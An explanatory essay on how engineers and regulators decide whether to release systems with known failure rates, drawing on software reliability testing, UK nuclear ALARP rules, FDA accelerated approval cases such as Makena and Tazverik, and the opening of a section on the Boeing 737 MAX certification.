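# How engineering professions decide when to release systems with known fallibility

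## The choice between releasing now and testing longer

Makers release drugs, aircraft, cars and software knowing that these products will sometimes fail. Before release, engineers usually have an estimate of how often a system fails in a stated use (its known failure rate). Depending on the field, a company, a regulator, or both in turn then decide whether that rate is low enough to release the system or whether to keep working on it first. Engineers and regulators have developed statistical tests and legal standards of acceptable risk to help with this decision. They have also developed ways to release a system on conditions and correct it afterwards.

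### Why systems go into use with faults

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from a difference between hardware and software. Hardware mostly fails because it wears out or its surroundings damage it. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are design errors that are present throughout its service. Its failures look random because the outside world supplies a stream of inputs, a few of which happen to trigger a fault. A faulty program therefore has a failure rate, much as a bearing does, although nothing in the program changes.

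Removing every fault before release is impractical because testers find the frequent ones first. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan ran programs until they failed, repaired the bug and ran them again. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 at the first bug, 0.0026 at the third and 0.00077 at the sixth. The first two repairs cut the failure rate more than 350-fold, and the next three cut it by a factor of about 3.4. A bug that appears once in N inputs takes an average of N inputs to find, so rarer bugs take longer to find.

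Butler and Finelli then extended the trend to a common target for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and at ten inputs a second, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. That figure comes from a line fitted to six data points and extrapolated far beyond them, so it's only good as an order of magnitude. Even without a precise number, the practical conclusion is that at some point the team stops looking while faults remain in the program. The same is true of any failure that appears by chance, whether in a drug or a brake.

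### Releasing too early and releasing too late

If a team releases a system too early, people suffer failures that a few more months of work would have removed, and if it releases too late, people who would have benefited carry on with whatever they used before. Statisticians who plan reliability tests attach a probability to each mistake. Butler and Finelli define the α error as the chance of rejecting a good system and the β error as the chance of accepting a bad one. With a fixed amount of testing, lowering one raises the other. More testing lowers both but delays the release.

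The harm from releasing too early is more visible than the harm from releasing too late. It has identifiable victims and usually leads to an investigation, whereas most people harmed by a delay never learn that they could have been better off. This gives regulators a reason to lean towards delay, and critics often complain that they lean too far. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), a plan for reforming nuclear regulation, repeats the phrase "Delay has a cost" and points out that Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, which ministers blame largely on fragmented and overcautious rules. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a response from a set of barristers, questions that framing. It argues that caution is a founding principle of the law where a regulatory failure could be catastrophic, and that ministers shouldn't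 relabel it as inefficiency.

The choice between releasing a system now and testing it longer is hard to settle in general, because it depends on how serious a failure would be, how often failures happen and whether anyone can repair the system once it is in use.

### A worked example

Suppose people use a system 1,000,000 times a month. Each use is worth 1 unit, 1 use in 1,000 fails, and each failure does 500 units of harm. Each month, the system produces 1,000,000 units of value and its 1,000 failures do 500,000 units of harm, for a net value of 500,000. Three more months of work would halve the failure rate and raise the monthly net value to 750,000. The makers care about the total net value over the next 12 months.

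If the makers release now and never improve the system, they get 12 × 0.5 = 6.0 million units. If they wait three months and release the better version, they get 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 million, so waiting is better if those are the only options. But they could also release now, keep working on it, and bring in the better version at month three, which yields 3 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 8.25 million.

The advantage of immediate release therefore depends on the revision being done. Staff may move to other projects, or everyone except the people affected by the failures may find them tolerable. If the probability of revision is q, immediate release is worth 6.0 + 2.25q million on average, which exceeds 6.75 million when q is greater than 1/3. This threshold is low because failures in this example cost fairly little. The table repeats the calculation for other costs, in millions of units over the 12 months.

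| Cost of one failure (units) | Release now, never revise | Wait three months | Release now, revise at month three | Chance of revision needed for immediate release to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.4 | 7.65 | 9.75 | none |
| 500 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 8.25 | above 1/3 |
| 800 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | above 5/6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | a tie even if revision is certain |
| 1,200 | −2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | cannot win |

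At 1,000 units per failure the first version only breaks even. Above that, every month in service before the revision loses value, and waiting is better however reliable the makers' promises are. (Above 2,000 units, the improved version isn't worth releasing either.)

A rare catastrophe can also reverse the answer, even when ordinary failures do little harm. Consider again a loss of 500 units per failure, but with a small chance that the first version causes some irreversible loss during its three months in service. Without that risk, immediate release with a certain revision beats waiting by 1.5 million units. Waiting is better if it would avert an expected loss greater than that. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1.5 billion units would exactly cancel the advantage. If the chance of revision is only one half, the margin shrinks to 375,000 units, so a much smaller expected loss is enough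 to favor waiting. This reasoning holds only if three more months of work would uncover the dangerous fault, since otherwise waiting just postpones the catastrophe.

This crude example assumes that the makers know the failure rate and the damage a failure would do in advance, and that work on the better version goes equally fast whether or not the first one is in service. Formal models of the best time to release software analyze the same trade-off in more detail, and economists put a separate value on waiting when a loss is irreversible. The calculation also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's injury, which is an ethical assumption that arithmetic can't justify.

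### What testing can show

The makers in the example know that 1 use in 1,000 fails. How would they determine that rate, and could they do the same for a much lower one?

If each of n independent trials has probability p of failure, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Any higher failure rate would produce a run without failures less than 5% of the time. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

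Modest reliability claims need relatively little testing. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. But a team that requires a failure-free run will often hold back a system that meets the claim. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the maximum rate claimed, has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A longer test that allows a few failures would reject fewer good systems but delay the release decision.

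Very low failure rates take impractically long to demonstrate by testing. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers need about three billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on one unit or 34 years on 10,000 units running in parallel. Butler and Finelli do a related calculation for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour. The expected wait for a single failure is then ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

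Butler and Finelli consider several possible ways around this. If a system seldom receives inputs, testers can simulate years of service quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same target would take 1.32 years. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Another idea is to run two separately written programs side by side. If each failed once in 30,000 inputs, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only about once in a billion inputs. Butler and Finelli don't accept the independence assumption, because no feasible experiment could confirm it at such low rates, and experiments with separately written programs have produced evidence against it.

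Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* reports that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirement.

Testing ten units for three more months adds about 22,000 hours. If nothing fails, those hours alone support a claim of one failure in roughly 7,300 hours, far short of one in a billion hours. Delay therefore can't do much to prove that a very rare failure is absent, but it can still be very useful if engineers spend the time finding and repairing a particular fault or redesigning a part they distrust.

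By contrast, a system in service goes through more trials than any laboratory could run. If the system in the example ran for a month without a particular kind of failure, its makers could put the rate of that failure below three in a million uses. But this evidence would come from people exposed to the risk. The 3/n rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble how people will use the system, so 3,000 repetitions of one easy case are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

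### Three standards for "safe enough"

To decide whether to release a system, someone has to say what failure rate is acceptable, even if the actual rate has been measured perfectly. Regulators have three main ways of setting that acceptable rate.

**A fixed numerical limit** set by the regulator is the plainest kind of acceptance criterion, meaning a result or condition that a system must meet before anyone approves its release. *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes one that Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies to reactor sites. Assessors count the people living in one-kilometre rings around a proposed site, out to 30 kilometres, and give more weight to those who live closer. They then check the density in each 30-degree slice of the circle against a benchmark equivalent to 5,000 people per square kilometre,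 and the density in each widening circle against 1,000. A site must pass every check. Fixed limits are attractive because developers know what they have to meet.

The figure is difficult to justify. In May 2025 a presidential order told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider fixed limits for radiation. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the commission kept its existing dose limits but declined to base the whole system on "go/no-go" thresholds, because the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. A limit is also of little use if nobody can show that a system meets it, which is usually the case for the most demanding limits.

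**Comparison with what the system replaces.** This standard requires the new system to do at least as well as the old one. Suppose the million monthly uses in the example now go through an older system that fails twice in 1,000 uses. The new one would halve the failures from the first day, so a three-month delay would mean 3,000 additional failures. A comparative claim can also be much easier to test, since 1,500 trials without a failure are enough to show that the new system's failure rate is below the old one's. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, uses a similar comparison for firms that want to depart from established good practice. Its guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"*, requires such firms to show that their own measures are "at least as effective" in controlling the risk.

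A raw comparison of the old and new systems' failure rates can mislead assessors, because the systems may serve different users under different conditions. A new system can also be better on average but worse for some group. If the old system was poor, improving on it is only weak evidence that the new one is good.

The British rule that risks be kept **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) obliges whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble needed to reduce it further would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk averted. The rule sets no general figure. Its definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE illustrates the extremes with a £1 million expense, which would be grossly disproportionate for saving five workers from bruised knees but plainly not for preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

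In most cases inspectors compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, without doing any calculation. When a technology is new or the hazard is large, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is worth taking if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, a firm must take the measure even when its costs exceed its benefits, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. The larger the risk, the further costs may exceed benefits, and HSE quotes a judicial remark to the same effect. HSE publishes no formula for deciding when costs become grossly disproportionate.

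In the worked example, ALARP can give a different answer from cost-benefit analysis. As a safety measure, the three-month delay averts 3,000 failures, worth 1.5 million units, but gives up 3 million units of use, so it fails a cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the makers could release now only if they showed that a sacrifice of twice the harm averted is grossly disproportionate, and it isn't obvious that they could. *Ways of Working* (2025), UK government guidance for the nuclear industry, counts only the sacrifice to the firm's own business towards the ALARP duty. If the makers earn a third of the value that users get, their sacrifice is 1 million units, which is less than the harm averted, and they would have to wait. The users' loss from the delay doesn't count towards the duty, although the regulator may consider some wider factors in its final decision.

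In practice, Britain combines ALARP with numerical risk bands. A framework HSE published in 1988 classes risks as intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. A firm may not normally run an intolerable risk, whatever the benefit, and may run a tolerable one only after reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

People still disagree about whether the tilt towards safety is right. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. (Nail's law firm had lobbied for a change in the test.) In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test with one that simply asks what is proportionate. The UK government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and complains that ONR guidance sets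 a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that promised clarifications of the risk definitions were over 90 days late.

According to HSE, a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still lead to harm, and only stopping the activity removes it entirely. The risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place is the **residual risk**, and releasing a system always means accepting some of it.

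Tests alone can't establish that the residual risk is small enough, so makers in high-hazard industries write a **safety case**, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It draws on test results, the design, experience with similar equipment and the planned safeguards, so engineers can argue for claims that no feasible test could support. Safety cases can also be padded. The UK government describes nuclear safety cases as excessively detailed documents that serve mainly to satisfy regulators, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends returning them to their original purpose, as documents for the firms that run the plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since published revised guidance intended to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate, according to World Nuclear News' *UK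 nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

### Conditional release

In the worked example, releasing early and revising later gave the best result, but only if the revision took place. **Conditional release** is meant to ensure that it does. It means release with stated limits on use and stated duties that continue afterwards. Each of its five parts affects a quantity in the example.

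*Limits on use* reduce the harm while the makers still know little about the system. Suppose they have misjudged the cost of a failure, which is really 2,000 units. A full release then loses 3 million units in the first three months, while a release to a tenth of the users loses 300,000. But if the original estimate was right, the limited release gains only 150,000 units in those months instead of 1.5 million. Engineers call it a staged rollout when the makers begin with a small share of users or places and widen the release only if the results are acceptable.

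The makers can learn which of these situations they are in by monitoring the system after release. At the expected rate, even a tenth of the users would encounter about 100 failures a month, enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly 20%. The makers also need to learn the consequences of each failure.

*A duty to correct* raises q, the chance that the improved version arrives. A deadline, with a penalty for missing it, gives a reason to finish the revision to a maker who might otherwise lose interest once the system is selling.

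A *withdrawal trigger* is a result or event, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to restrict or remove the system. In the example, two failures per 1,000 uses would eliminate the system's value, so the makers might set the trigger there. Setting it before release matters because the people who would later have to admit the problem are often the people who approved the system.

Someone must have the authority to act when a trigger is met. The UK government found that when British nuclear regulators disagree, "no-one is empowered to step in", and it plans a commission to settle such disputes. A trigger has the same weakness if it obliges "the project" to respond but no named person can order a withdrawal.

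A revision procedure is the agreed way of monitoring, correcting, restricting or withdrawing a released system. Something close to conditional release already exists in places that don't call it that. According to the UK government's nuclear guidance, a regulator may judge a firm not fully compliant and still let it past a "hold point", a stage of a project that needs the regulator's permission. But unless there is a deadline for correcting the shortfall and a person able to halt the work, that permission would be closer to an ordinary release with a known fault.

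Release conditions work best against failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive. If the first failure could be catastrophic, monitoring may reveal the problem too late for engineers to revise the system. Limits on use can still make that failure less likely or less harmful, but the release decision depends mostly on the safety case and on what engineers could find out beforehand.

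## Drugs approved before their benefit is confirmed: the FDA's accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a form of conditional release, called accelerated approval, since 1992. It introduced this route during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients could expect to die before an ordinary trial finished. The FDA lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale based on early evidence, but the maker must then complete a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The FDA converts the approval into a full one if they do, and may withdraw it if they don't.

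### What the early evidence leaves open

To get ordinary approval, a maker has to show that its drug improves either something patients care about directly, such as how long they live, or a measurement that earlier research has validated as a substitute. The standard method is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or the existing treatment. A useless drug can still pass by luck, and trial designers by convention hold the probability of this, the **false-positive rate**, to 2.5%. (Medical statisticians call this mistake a Type I error, though it corresponds to Butler and Finelli's β error.) Designers usually also enroll enough patients to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing.

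Accelerated approval loosens the requirements for what a trial must measure. The drug's maker may use a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that stands in for the benefit, such as tumor shrinkage instead of longer survival. It may also use an early event in the course of the patient's disease, which the FDA calls an intermediate clinical endpoint. US law requires the effect on either endpoint to be "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, and the FDA must consider how severe and how rare the disease is and what other treatments exist.

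The FDA sets out the risks in *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). Patients may take a toxic drug that never turns out to help them. The early trials also tend to be smaller or shorter than usual, so they reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. By the 3/n rule, if none of the 100 patients in a study has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be 3%.

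The 2.5% is only the chance of luck producing the effect on the surrogate. Even if a drug really shrinks tumors, patients may not live longer. The law doesn't require anyone to estimate how often that happens, so a drug can go on sale without a known failure rate for the benefit patients want.

### Setting the error rate by the severity of the disease

The FDA could also take more risk for dying patients by keeping the usual endpoints but accepting more false positives. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate how high a false-positive rate it should allow. They note that the FDA's published descriptions of its faster routes mention no change in the statistical threshold, and that medicine took the conventional thresholds from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published the analysis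 in the *Journal of Econometrics*, but the figures below come from the working paper.

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a new drug is equally likely to work by a fixed amount or to do nothing except cause side effects. They define c₁ as the harm each patient suffers from side effects when the FDA approves a useless drug, and c₂ as the harm each patient suffers from the disease when it rejects a useful one. They measure both on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using US burden-of-disease data for 2010. For c₂, they add the year's deaths to the years people lived with disability, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. For c₁, they use 0.07 throughout.

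A trial exposes participants to the side effects of a drug that may be useless, and if the drug works, each extra participant delays its release to everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the trial's size and the threshold for approval together to minimize the total expected harm.

For a trial of a given size, a little calculus gives the best pass mark:

λ = μ/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/μ

Here λ is the pass mark, the score a drug has to exceed, and μ is the average score of a drug that works. A useless drug scores zero on average. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark is μ/2, halfway between the two averages. The pass mark gets lower as the disease gets worse compared with the side effects.

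| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients in each arm of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.05% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

In pancreatic cancer, missing a useful drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so the best false-positive rate is 11 times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which on average does less harm to those who have it, the best rate is about half the conventional rate. Montazerhodjat and Lo analyzed 25 leading causes of death and found that the best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of them and below it for five.

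The direction of this result is more convincing than the numbers. The analysis counts the whole harm of the disease as the harm of rejecting a useful drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. If a useful drug for pancreatic cancer instead removed a tenth of the harm, the formula would give a best rate of about 8% for a trial of the same size. The best rate would also be about 8% if the drug were a cure but only one candidate in ten worked, instead of one in two. With both changes, it would fall to about 1.4%, which is stricter than the convention. The analysis also assumes a fixed harm from side effects, which is doubtful because cancer drugs are often far more toxic than the average treatment.

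The threshold may also affect which drugs companies bring forward. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that knows more than the regulator about its own drug and tests it only if the expected revenue exceeds the cost of the trial. Suppose a trial costs $50 million, a useless drug has a 0.5% chance of passing, and approval would bring in $100 billion. The expected revenue from testing the useless drug is then $500 million, so the company would run the trial. The paper concludes that current thresholds are too loose for drugs that lucrative and too strict for much less profitable ones. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) also suggests loosening the standard for less lucrative drugs.

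The FDA has issued draft guidance on using Bayesian statistics in drug trials. But the first design method the draft proposes is to calibrate the trial to the usual false-positive rate, according to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

Montazerhodjat and Lo also treat approval as final. If the FDA could reliably find and remove useless drugs soon after approval, approving one would do less harm and a looser standard would be easier to justify. How much looser the standard could be depends on what happens to drugs after they go on sale.

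### How the early approvals turned out

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 indications (approved uses) of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. All had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a benefit only if the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

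By that standard, 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a benefit, the figure that OncLive and other outlets put in their headlines. Another 19 (41%) had not, and Liu and colleagues found no results yet for the other seven. Without those seven, the success rate is 51%.

A drug that doesn't extend survival in a trial may still be useful, and we should expect some disappointments from a program that accepts early evidence. If every accelerated approval later proved sound, the FDA would probably be waiting too long to approve drugs. The study's limits could also have skewed its results in either direction. OncLive reports that the study may have overstated the benefit because it relied on published data, while Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) notes that the study left out evidence from large studies other than the confirmatory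 trials.

The FDA's response to these results is harder to defend. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, 22% of the 46 indications had left the market, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. That leaves 29 with full approval. Since only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, at least nine of the 29 got full approval without showing either. Liu and colleagues also looked at a wider group of 48 conversions to full approval and found that 29 of them relied on surrogate measures, although the follow-up trials were supposed to resolve the doubt about a surrogate.

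Over the years studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list, which covers only cancer drugs, had 31 indications in May 2026, with a median time from approval to withdrawal of about 3.8 years. Ukoniq's approval for lymphoma lasted less than 16 months, whereas Celebrex's approval for preventing growths in the bowel lasted more than 12 years.

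Many withdrawn indications belong to drugs that are still sold for another cancer, so doctors can keep prescribing them for the old use. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports on a study in which use of such drugs declined after a negative confirmatory trial, so doctors correct some of the error themselves once a result exists.

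### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. It stayed on the market for 12 years, and the records of its withdrawal show how those years were spent.

The original trial ran from 1999 to 2002. Women on the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks, but the researchers had not designed the trial to test whether the babies were healthier. The FDA decided that later birth was reasonably likely to mean healthier babies and made a second trial, PROLONG, a condition of approval. PROLONG enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first trial. It found no improvement in the babies' health and did not reproduce the delay in birth that the FDA had based its approval on.

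| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| 2019 | PROLONG finds no benefit |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal, and the owner asks for a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and outside advisers vote 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale |
| January 2023 | The presiding officer reports |
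| March 2023 | The owner offers to withdraw the drug after a 21-week wind-down |
| April 2023 | The FDA refuses the delay and withdraws approval at once |

PROLONG took about eight of the 12 years to produce a result. Such trials are difficult partly because half the participants may get a placebo, and a patient who can get the drug from her doctor has little reason to accept that risk. In *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, Witten (2023) quotes the patient representative among the advisers on joining a trial while Makena was on sale: "I would find a way to get it." Most of PROLONG's participants came from outside the United States, which later gave Makena's owner, Covis Pharma, grounds to dispute the result.

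A maker also has less reason to hurry its trial once the drug is on sale. Success would mostly protect revenue the company already has, rather than bring in new revenue as it would before approval, and failure would end that revenue. Sales continue until the trial finishes. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes growing scrutiny of a process that lets companies charge high prices before they complete their trials. Makena's five successive owners would have had to finish its study against their own financial interest, though this doesn't show that any of them stalled.

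After the trial failed, the FDA took more than a year to propose withdrawal and another two and a half years to carry it out. BioSpace's *FDA Intends to Withdraw Approval of Only Treatment for Reducing Preterm Birth* (2020) reported that Makena and its generic copies could stay on sale during the process. The acting commissioner stood aside because she had worked on the case earlier. Witten spent a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions and assembling a panel of advisers. These steps protect a company from a hasty decision, but patients kept taking the drug in the meantime.

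At the hearing, Covis agreed that PROLONG had not confirmed the benefit, and the advisers voted 15–0 that it had not. Covis argued that the trial had failed because it enrolled women at lower risk, and pointed to 87 higher-risk participants who seemed to benefit on a measure the company had introduced after the trial. The FDA's drug center replied that anyone who searches a failed trial for a group that did well is likely to find one by chance. It had checked the groups defined in advance, including those at higher risk, and found no effect in any. The advisers voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence didn't show Makena to be effective. Several added that nobody had shown it to be ineffective either.

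Covis also argued that women would join a new trial more readily if Makena stayed on sale, and cited surveys of patients and doctors. One adviser agreed, because patients might distrust a drug that the FDA had just removed. The drug center's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) takes the opposite view, that a placebo-controlled trial was infeasible while the drug remained approved. The center's position seems stronger, because researchers routinely test drugs that are not on sale.

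Even then, the FDA did not have to withdraw approval. Witten emphasizes that under the law the agency "may" do so after a failed confirmatory trial. Covis appealed to this discretion, citing two drugs that the FDA had left on the market after their confirmatory trials failed, the blood-pressure drug Proamatine and the lung cancer drug Iressa. Iressa's original approval lasted almost nine years. The drug center answered that those cases differed from Covis's.

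According to Fortune (2023), Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. In earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. The FDA had relied on companies to cooperate, and when one refused, it had only a slow procedure for removing the drug.

### Requiring the trial to start first

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA can also set conditions for the trial, such as enrollment targets and a completion date, and makers must report their progress about every 180 days. If a maker doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence, the FDA can use an expedited procedure to withdraw the approval. Congress also revised the withdrawal procedure but exempted cases already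 in progress, so Makena's continued under the old rules.

Starting the trial first addresses both of the problems that slowed Makena. Patients enroll while the trial is the main way to get the drug, and the maker has a reason to start the trial because it can't sell the drug until it does. The FDA explained how it meant to use the new power in two draft guidance documents issued for comment, a general one in December 2024 and the January 2025 paper on what counts as "underway". It marked the January draft "Not for Implementation", and even a final version wouldn't bind the agency or the companies. The power to demand an early start comes from the law, so it doesn't depend on either draft.

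Under the January draft, a trial counts as underway if it has a realistic completion date, the maker's progress and plans give enough assurance of timely completion, and the first participants have enrolled. The FDA says it generally intends to require that the trial be underway before approval. When it expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may require the maker to finish enrolling beforehand. A maker can also run a single trial, using early results on the surrogate to support accelerated approval and keeping the same patients in the trial until researchers can measure the real benefit.

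The draft allows exceptions. The FDA may waive the requirement for some rare diseases, or when a trial depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as an outbreak. If a maker misses its agreed benchmarks, the agency will consider the explanation and decide whether to approve the drug anyway. That flexibility is reasonable for a disease with a few hundred patients, but it also lets an official under pressure to approve a promising drug accept a plan for a trial instead of progress on it.

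The law does less about trials that finish but don't confirm a benefit. The FDA still has to decide whether to withdraw the drug, and it can accept a surrogate endpoint as confirmation.

### Tazverik

Tazverik, a cancer drug made by the French company Ipsen, left the market in 2026 much more quickly once safety problems emerged. The FDA had granted it accelerated approval in January 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare cancer, and in June 2020 for follicular lymphoma. Ipsen was testing it with two other drugs in lymphoma patients in the SYMPHONY-1 trial when an independent committee monitoring the data saw that some participants were developing new blood cancers.

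HCN's *Tazemetostat Withdrawn Over Secondary Primary Cancer Risk* reports that 18 of 318 participants (5.7%) developed secondary cancers, and three of the 18 died. Rates were higher with Tazverik than without it, according to BioSpace's *Ipsen Pulls Cancer Drug Amid Risk of Secondary Malignancies* (2026). The committee advised that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and on 9 March Ipsen announced that it was withdrawing the drug for both diseases (RTTNews, *Ipsen Withdraws Tazverik Following Safety Concerns In SYMPHONY-1 Trial*, 2026). The FDA then warned patients and doctors that it judged the risks greater than the benefits. It had formally withdrawn the approval by late June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug*.

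New cancers are easier to notice than a missing benefit, because a monitoring committee can count them during the trial and compare the groups, whereas researchers usually need years of follow-up to judge a drug's effect on survival. Ipsen also had little financial reason to resist withdrawing Tazverik, since it told investors that the withdrawal would not affect its forecasts. Nevertheless, the drug had been on sale for six years by then. The sarcoma patients lost a treatment because of results from a trial that tested a combination of drugs in a different disease.

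### Early access and unproven drugs

The argument for accepting such risks is strongest for dying patients who have no other treatment. A patient with late-stage pancreatic cancer can't wait three years for a trial to finish, and will die of the disease however careful the FDA is. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite a series of public meetings the FDA held, which showed that patients and the agency weigh risks against benefits differently.

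Their figures allow a rough test of this argument. If a drug works with probability p, making it available is better than withholding it when p × c₂ > (1 − p) × c₁, or p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The drug needs only a 9% chance of working for pancreatic cancer, but about 58% for prostate cancer. If p were 51%, the success rate among the completed cancer trials, early access would be justified for pancreatic cancer but not for prostate cancer. But a pancreatic cancer drug that removes only a tenth of the harm needs about a 50% chance of working, so the case for early access is much weaker for drugs that promise a few extra months than for a possible cure.

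Similar arguments came up at the Makena hearing, which concerned a serious condition with no other approved treatment. Some women credited the drug with helping them. Other speakers wanted patients and their doctors to make the decision together. Covis said that withdrawal would do the most harm to minority women, who have more preterm births. Ellenberg, one of the advisers, answered that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". Others worried about the children, because one study had linked exposure to the hormone in the womb with cancer later in life. The drug center considered that study limited but did not dismiss it.

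Liu, the cancer study's lead author, objects less to early approval than to the trials that follow it. He told RAPS (2024), a publication for regulatory professionals, that these trials often end long after approval and still leave considerable doubt about whether a drug works. His co-author Cliff wants the FDA to make sure that confirmatory trials are large enough to measure outcomes that matter to patients, and wants doctors to tell patients how uncertain the benefit is. An unproven drug on the market can also make new treatments for the same condition harder to develop, as the drug center argued about Makena.

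Much of the patients' case depends on the chance that the drug works, and a confirmatory trial changes that chance. Women at risk of another early birth had one favorable trial of Makena to consider until PROLONG, a larger trial, found no benefit. The drug's known risks, including blood clots, had not changed. The case for letting these women have Makena in 2011 was therefore much stronger than the case for keeping it on sale in 2020.

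## An airliner kept in service with a known fault: the Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

After an airliner crash, regulators may have to decide whether the rest of the fleet can keep flying before they fully understand the cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced that decision when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Within days it suspected the flight-control software, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote that software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, before the new software was ready.

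### The one-in-a-billion rule

Before airlines can use a new airliner, its maker must show the FAA that the design meets the certification regulations. Section 25.1309, which governs most onboard systems, sets lower permitted probabilities for more severe failures. Under the accompanying guidance, a "major" failure, which cuts safety margins or adds noticeably to the pilots' work, may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which may kill or badly injure a few people, and once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft.

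Regulators derived the last figure from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

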